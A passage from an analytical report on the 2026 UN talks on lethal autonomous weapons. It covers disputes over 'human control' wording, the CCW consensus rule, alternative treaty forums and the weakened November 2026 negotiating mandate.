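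By July the chair's draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep that requirement. The draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC wanted that limit restored. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the list of control measures and add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". It also said that a ban on weapons that target people, which the draft lacked, could wait for treaty negotiations.

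In the final week the chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" and dropping the reference to the number of engagements. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it would be taken to mean that a machine could control itself. Britain preferred the new order because human mechanisms are only some of the controls that armed forces place on a weapon. Belgium pointed out that the original phrase was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the reference to the number of engagements to be restored, while Denmark supported removing it.

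The GGE adopted its report on the night of 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats the following week that the report requires control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states cut predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with ethical considerations and references to design and development. The cuts most weaken the condition that a commander must know the weapon. In den Bosch said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. An army could claim to meet this requirement because its tests went well, even if it couldn't explain any of the weapon's choices.

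### Who resists the word, and who resists the duty

The United States has objected most openly to the word "control". In March its delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Laura Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan gave a good answer in September: care describes how a person behaves, while control requires the capacity to act. A diligent commander could therefore satisfy a duty of care while using a weapon that nobody could restrain.

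The American position in September was closer to the campaigners' than the dispute over wording suggests. The delegation accepted that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but it wanted any duty to intervene or deactivate a weapon to apply only where feasible.

Other governments mainly resist the duty. Israel wanted the measures listed as tools for use "where appropriate", and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. China wanted human control at the core of the text but found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive. Russia also calls human control important but would let each state decide its forms and methods. A United Nations transcript of the last day records that Turkey joined the consensus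 on the understanding that the references to control set no new legal standard.

### Is the term too vague?

The American case against a fixed standard is that no single threshold for human control suits every weapon. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani make this case in *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. A defence against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition in a city, and they warn that a rigid rule could force operators into constant manual control.

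Singapore made a similar point about a proposal from Ireland that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore said nobody could do that against missiles that arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the phrase did not mean constant control. If the law requires a fresh judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

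Panama rejected the charge of vagueness outright because states have discussed human control for more than ten years. Those discussions show that the idea is familiar, but not that it is precise. The ICRC gives a better answer. It would make every measure compulsory but let the details vary, so a commander would always have to limit how long a weapon operates, though no treaty would set the number of minutes. One rule could then cover both the ship and the munition. Existing law works in much the same way, and the United States itself relies on the term "feasible", which no treaty defines in hours or metres.

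The objection still has some force, because a rule requiring a time limit doesn't settle whether six hours over a town is too long. An army that wanted six hours would argue that the context allowed it. Sri Lanka expected militaries to use "operational context" in this way to lower the standard. Negotiators could reduce the problem with a few firm rules for the worst cases, such as a ban on searching populated areas without a working radio link.

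### Operators who approve everything

A person can also take part in a decision to strike without having meaningful control over it. Mako and Al-Thani describe Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of human targets early in the Gaza war. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the system had a reported error rate of 10%. At that speed, one operator could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong if the operator caught no errors.

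Part of the cause is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own doubts. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that this bias and opaque software together weaken a decision-maker's ability to apply the law. Nigeria and Bangladesh similarly feared that the GGE's phrase "directly or indirectly" might allow control in name only.

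Campaigners reply that the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such approvals. They argue that an operator who has twenty seconds and does not know why the software chose a person does not understand the weapon's effects, so the approval shouldn't count as meaningful control. The December draft partly addressed this concern with a recommendation that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

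The reply works only for weapons that the treaty covers. Lavender proposed targets and people approved them, so it was not an autonomous weapon system. The GGE's draft definition likewise includes only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. An army could add a confirmation step and argue that the control rule no longer applied. To prevent this, negotiators would have to define what counts as intervention, for instance by requiring that the operator have enough time and information to refuse.

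## The consensus rule and the search for another forum

In den Bosch could not settle any of the disputes over human control by calling a vote. Under the consensus rule, any one of the CCW's 128 member states can defeat a proposal by objecting to it.

The rule also weakens texts that nobody formally blocks. Without agreement there is no mandate for further talks, which a government opposed to a treaty can accept. Governments that want a treaty therefore have to keep softening the wording until the last objector agrees.

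### The 2021 and 2022 meetings

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years to decide the convention's next steps. At the sixth, in December 2021, most members wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). The Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called the need for one urgent, and Austria, New Zealand and South Africa asked for negotiations. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol.

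The conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" for another year. That wording committed nobody to negotiations or a treaty. Stop Killer Robots said it fell "shockingly short" of what was needed, and in a press release republished by UNA-UK the coalition accused a minority including the United States and Russia of holding the majority hostage. Switzerland and 15 other states said, more diplomatically, that governments should invoke consensus to protect their positions "seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

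In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days to this dispute and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, eight states proposed a two-tier protocol, similar to what the coalition wanted. The GGE's final report left out the details of any such agreement and recommended renewing the existing mandate.

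States disagreed even over how many days the GGE should meet in 2023. Most wanted 20, while Russia and a few others wanted fewer. The CCW's members settled on ten in November 2022, after several hours of informal talks. Bargaining under the consensus rule favors states that want fewer days, because without agreement there may be no meetings at all. Russia also insisted that civil society leave the informal talks, and the chair gave in, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

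At that meeting the coalition described the CCW as deadlocked. It blamed the consensus procedure for a "repeated failure to launch negotiations" and said that states insisting on holding the discussions only at the CCW were "increasingly complicit". The coalition's account was written by Ousman Noor, who, like Ramsay-Jones, had given input to the 2021 joint civil society statement. It gives the coalition's view, not necessarily Ramsay-Jones's. SGI signed the interfaith statement of May 2023, which included a milder complaint about slow progress.

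The coalition was right about the deadlock, but the consensus rule only partly explains it. In 1995, states agreed in the same forum to ban blinding lasers before any army depended on them. By contrast, several of the CCW's most powerful members are already investing in autonomous weapons. A voting rule would have let the majority adopt a text in 2021, but those members would still have opposed it.

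### Who could block each route

The CCW's usual route to a protocol gives every member a veto at each stage, from the mandate to the final text. Article 8 of the convention provides a less familiar route. A member can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 states, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this route as a fallback if the members cannot agree on a mandate by consensus.

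Article 8 would let states begin negotiations, but those negotiations might not produce a treaty. The article requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend the conference and claim a veto over the finished text. Supporters would then have to argue about procedure before turning to weapons.

The General Assembly can start a treaty process by vote, so no single state can block it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. The Assembly also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. More than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW, and an Assembly process would give them a say.

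A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as states did over anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, the CCW had failed to agree on a ban, and a government then invited others that shared its aim. The organisers choose the voting rules and the deadline, so opponents can only stay away or try to persuade participants to weaken the text. Amnesty International's Verity Coyle recommended such a process for autonomous weapons after one of the failed meetings in Geneva. In 2022, Human Rights Watch recommended that states leave the CCW for one of these two alternatives and decide by majority vote.

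Much the same states would probably stay out of a treaty whether the Assembly or a group of willing states started the process. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted in October 2026 against a resolution that only urged the CCW to negotiate, and China abstained. Few of them would be likely to join a treaty from a process they couldn't control. Some of Russia's neighbours might also hesitate. ThePrint notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

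### A treaty without the leading military powers

The main objection to leaving the CCW is that the resulting treaty would not bind the countries building the most advanced weapons. Japan's government argued in 2024 that, in a harsh security environment, rules are effective only if states make them by consensus and the countries with advanced technology take part. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that under such a treaty Japan would accept limits on its own weapons while neighbouring countries' weapons stayed outside the rules.

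This is a serious point, but it overstates what the CCW can deliver, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. Of the CCW's 128 members, 111 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. Russia could therefore spend years weakening a protocol on autonomous weapons, let it pass and then never join. The CCW's real advantage is that the major military powers attend its meetings, where other governments can question and perhaps persuade them.

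The coalition replies that states which still value international law should make the rules without the others, partly to protect "key norms and principles". A treaty is meant to change what outsiders do by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy or to use alongside allies. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and most have stopped, including a few that never joined the treaty banning them. Outsiders also sometimes join later. China abstained when the Assembly voted on the Arms Trade Treaty and joined it seven years later.

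The nuclear ban is a less encouraging precedent, since none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty also show that even member states can abandon a norm when they fear invasion. Autonomous weapons may be more like nuclear weapons than mines in this respect. Armies had used mines for decades before the ban, and campaigners could point to thousands of maimed civilians. Autonomous weapons are new, so generals can still hope for large benefits from them, and the public can identify few victims.

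A treaty among willing states would probably affect its own members most. Their armies would have to follow it and their companies would have to stop selling prohibited weapons, which matters because the technology is spreading well beyond the leading powers. It would probably have little effect on Russia during a war. The benefits would be modest, but supporters can fairly compare them with what the CCW is likely to achieve, and it has so far produced no protocol on autonomous weapons.

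### The General Assembly since 2023

The Assembly has taken up the subject every year since 2023, and has so far used its votes to press the CCW to make progress. In its first resolution it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, in its second it set up consultations in New York, and in its third it urged the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations. By October 2026 the First Committee was asking those members to start negotiating.

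The number of states voting in favour in the First Committee was high from the start and has not grown. It was 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. But each resolution called for more than the last, so in a sense support did grow. The United States, however, voted for the mild text of 2023 and against the call for negotiations in 2026.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could attend, and they could discuss ethics and human rights more freely than in the GGE, where most of the debate is about international humanitarian law. Delegates had no power to adopt anything. The meeting could have started a separate treaty process, but the next two resolutions sent the matter back to Geneva. Many governments evidently wanted the Assembly to put pressure on the CCW without replacing it, so the 163 votes do not show that every government voting in favour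 wanted an Assembly treaty.

In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In a response republished in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, the coalition welcomed the common ground on a two-tier approach and complained that a small group had abused the consensus rule to weaken earlier texts. After that autumn's Assembly vote, Stop Killer Robots called the common ground "a good enough starting point" for negotiations with any willing states.

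By August 2026 the coalition counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on this basis, 66 of them members of the CCW, and 130 that supported a legally binding instrument in general. Campaigners tend to quote the larger number, but the smaller one is a better guide to what could happen next, because a government can favour a treaty in principle for years without agreeing to start work on it. After the GGE's last session in September, Human Rights Watch put the number ready to negotiate at 76, including 70 CCW members.

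The 70 supporting states exceeded the 65 that Article 8 requires to call a conference, so in principle they could already have called one over Russian and American objections. But some may have backed negotiations only on the understanding that everyone would take part, and those states might not have agreed to call a conference over those objections.

### How the November 2026 mandate lost its verb

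There were three rival plans before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the GGE to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, proposed two years (Magnus Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States wanted a non-binding document.

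The United States argued in its working paper that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first argument has some merit, because protocols often take years to come into force. But the United States proposed to finish only a first version by the end of 2029, at least a year after both rival drafts were due.

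| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The most detailed account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, but a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 states supporting a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

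By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, although hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. During the night, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" in place of the protocol, and then gave up the presumption as well.

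At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text on the screen still required the GGE to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected even so to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

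Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his title, but his account of the last hours supports the charge against Russia much better. He attributes the final objections to Russia alone, although he says the United States had helped to gradually weaken the text and it had openly asked for a non-binding outcome. It is hard to know how the United States would have acted if Russia had given way, because the consensus rule lets a second opponent stay silent while the first objects.

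### The outcome beside the demand

Under the decision, the GGE is to draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. 日本時事新聞, citing the official final document, reports that the GGE will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. A binding protocol is one option. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028.

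In August the coalition had said that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument" was acceptable, and that one year was enough. The decision instead allows two years of drafting, with no promise of a binding result. The coalition and SGI had also wanted a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but the decision does not commit the GGE to any prohibition. The conference endorsed the elements the GGE had agreed in September, but the ICRC pointed out that these mostly restate general principles of existing law. Even if states turned them into a protocol unchanged, it would not be the treaty that the coalition and SGI had asked for.

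There was some progress. According to the United Nations (2025), the previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The new one is to write the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal by the end of 2026.

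The coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk" because armies are already using the technology. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw the number of states that wanted one as a strong signal.

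Nakamitsu's description is fair to the diplomats, who kept the talks going at a conference that never adopted its agenda. But the treaty's supporters still face a problem, because the GGE must also reach consensus on its recommendation in 2028, and Russia or the United States can object to a binding protocol then as easily as in 2026. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. In August, however, the coalition had told governments that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations.
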